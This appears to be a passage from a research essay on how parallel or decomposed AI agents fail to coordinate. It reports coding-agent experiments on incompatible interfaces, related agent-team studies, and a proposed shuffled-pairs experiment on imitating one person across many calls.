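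The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final program passed all the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 85 of the 155 pairs. The open-weight figures are averages over six combinations of model and software, each tested on all 155.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, complementary | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 86 | 62 | 72 | 60 |
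| Two isolated agents | 57 | 16 | 53 | 19 |
| Two agents that know about each other | 60 | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 63 | 20 | 66 | 24 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished work | 77 | 54 | 71 | 60 |

The researchers tried three ways of merging the isolated agents' code and counted a success if any of them worked, so a clumsy merge alone doesn't explain the low scores.

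To separate incompatible choices from ordinary mistakes, they also let agents working on contradictory pairs debug their code against the tests for their own tasks. A single Opus agent with both sets of tests then succeeded 98% of the time. Two isolated agents did better than they had without debugging, but still succeeded only 38% of the time.

Mediratta and colleagues also inspected the failed Opus runs. When one agent did both tasks, 92% of failures were ordinary mistakes, such as putting code in the wrong function. When two agents worked in parallel on contradictory tasks, 58% of failures were cases where each half worked alone but no combination of the two worked. On complementary tasks, 53% of failures came from code that merged cleanly but used different names, function inputs or data formats. If that share applies to the isolated agents, which failed on 43% of complementary pairs,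 incompatible conventions caused failures in about 23% of those pairs.

This is a large effect, but the researchers selected tasks that require coordination, so it doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary work. Users of coding agents often try to avoid these failures. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people who run several agents at once, 11 of 14 participants divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's outputs. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes planning this division in advance, so that agents running at the same time work on separate parts of the code, and changes to an interface go in before the code that relies on it. The plan helps only if it identifies the parts correctly and the agents keep to them.

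### When agents can see each other's work

Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code recovered most of the loss for Opus and nearly all of it for the open-weight models. This approach used about as many tokens as running two isolated agents. The result supports having later calls take account of earlier answers, at least when those answers are available in full.

However, in 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones, the second agent replaced the earlier work instead of building on it. Runs with overwriting satisfied both requirements 26% of the time, compared with 55% for other runs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30%, apparently because they took the edits for failed attempts at their own task. A copy of Hugh who sees that another copy discounted future costs might likewise take this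 for a mistake and undo it, leaving the tree just as inconsistent.

Messages helped the agents less than finished work did. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before they started editing. The agents agreed on something concrete, such as a name or who would edit which code, in 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks and 74% of those about complementary tasks. Some of these agents still failed because one of them changed a variable name or the order of some lines and caused a merge conflict.

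*AECP* (2026) summarises similar findings from CooperBench, an earlier benchmark. Agents failed to use what their partners had told them, didn't make changes they had promised, or never shared the information they needed for a joint decision. Isolated calls can't break promises to each other, but they have no shared information unless the parent supplies it.

### Larger teams and other tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, including isolated agents and agents under a coordinator. It tests 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with equal computing budgets.

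The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, agents with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, and teams whose agents worked in isolation did worst.

Kim and colleagues also report that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator that checked their work. These figures concern errors in the records of the agents' steps, so they don't mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often. They also don't separate incompatible choices from mistakes that nobody caught. Dividing a fixed budget among several agents leaves less for each one, which could lower their scores even if they never contradicted each other. The study is good evidence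 that dividing some tasks among agents hurts performance, but it doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from contradiction.

### From coding agents to one imitated human

Both agents in an Opus pair were copies of the same model and shared its coding habits, but they still sometimes chose incompatible interfaces. An imitator of Hugh is also one model answering many questions, so using the same model for every call probably won't be enough to keep its conventions consistent.

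A shared draw would have helped with some types of task but not others. If two copies draw the same Hugh, and he nearly always uses dictionaries, the lookup function and the code that calls it should fit together. The shared draw wouldn't help two agents whose new options compete for the same position, because neither agent knows about the other's option. Somebody has to tell at least one of them.

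A parent in a tree is better placed to specify the interface between two subquestions than anyone in the coding experiment was, because it writes both of them. The two coding agents received tasks that were meant to come from different people. The failure rates of isolated coding agents therefore probably overestimate how often a tree would fail on conventions that a parent can foresee. But a parent that has never seen a maintenance budget may not foresee the need for a convention on discounting.

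Code is also more sensitive to small differences than people are. If one function stores a fare under "price" and another looks it up under "cost", the program may crash, while a person reading two reports would understand both words. But a crash is easy to notice. When a person adds a discounted cost to an undiscounted one, the total can look reasonable.

A copy of Hugh might also be able to coordinate with other copies by asking himself what they would choose and choosing the same thing. The coding experiment gives little support for this. Telling agents that they had a partner raised Opus's success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 26%, which wasn't statistically significant, and made no difference on average for the open-weight models. But those agents didn't know what their partners were working on. Hugh might do better if he knew that another copy was pricing the other design and that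 somebody would compare their answers.

These experiments provide fairly good evidence that incompatible interfaces can ruin combined work. None of them measured conflicting values, and they provide almost no evidence about how often a tree would select something like design B.

### An experiment that changes only the joint distribution

None of the experiments above kept a decomposition fixed while changing only whether its calls drew independently or shared a draw. The two-halves program suggests a simple way to do it:

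1. Train or prompt an imitator with some of a person's answers, leaving several of his habits uncertain.
2. Sample 200 descriptions of what he might be like.
3. For each description, have separate calls write the two halves of the program. Both calls see the same description.
4. Test the 200 matching pairs, in which both halves come from the same description.
5. Shuffle the second halves so that each first half gets a partner from a different description, and test the 200 mixed pairs.

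Every half appears once among the matching pairs and once among the mixed ones, so any systematic difference in success comes from how the halves are paired. If matching pairs worked 80% of the time and mixed pairs 65%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 135 pairs of each kind, according to a standard calculation for two separate samples.

The researchers should also test each half against the convention its author used. If both halves pass alone but fail together, the choices were incompatible. If one fails alone, its author made a mistake. For a deeper tree, they could keep the bottom subquestions fixed, shuffle their answers between runs, and have the parents answer again.

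The same method works for facts and values. On questions of fact, a shared description might make the results worse by hiding errors. On questions of value, researchers could count how often no single set of weights would support the final choice.

Researchers could also add the conventions to the questions and repeat the test. If the gap between matching and mixed pairs disappeared, clearer questions would be enough for that task. If it remained, the copies would still be making some choice that the researchers hadn't anticipated and the questions didn't cover. But the test can detect only dependence that comes from the descriptions.
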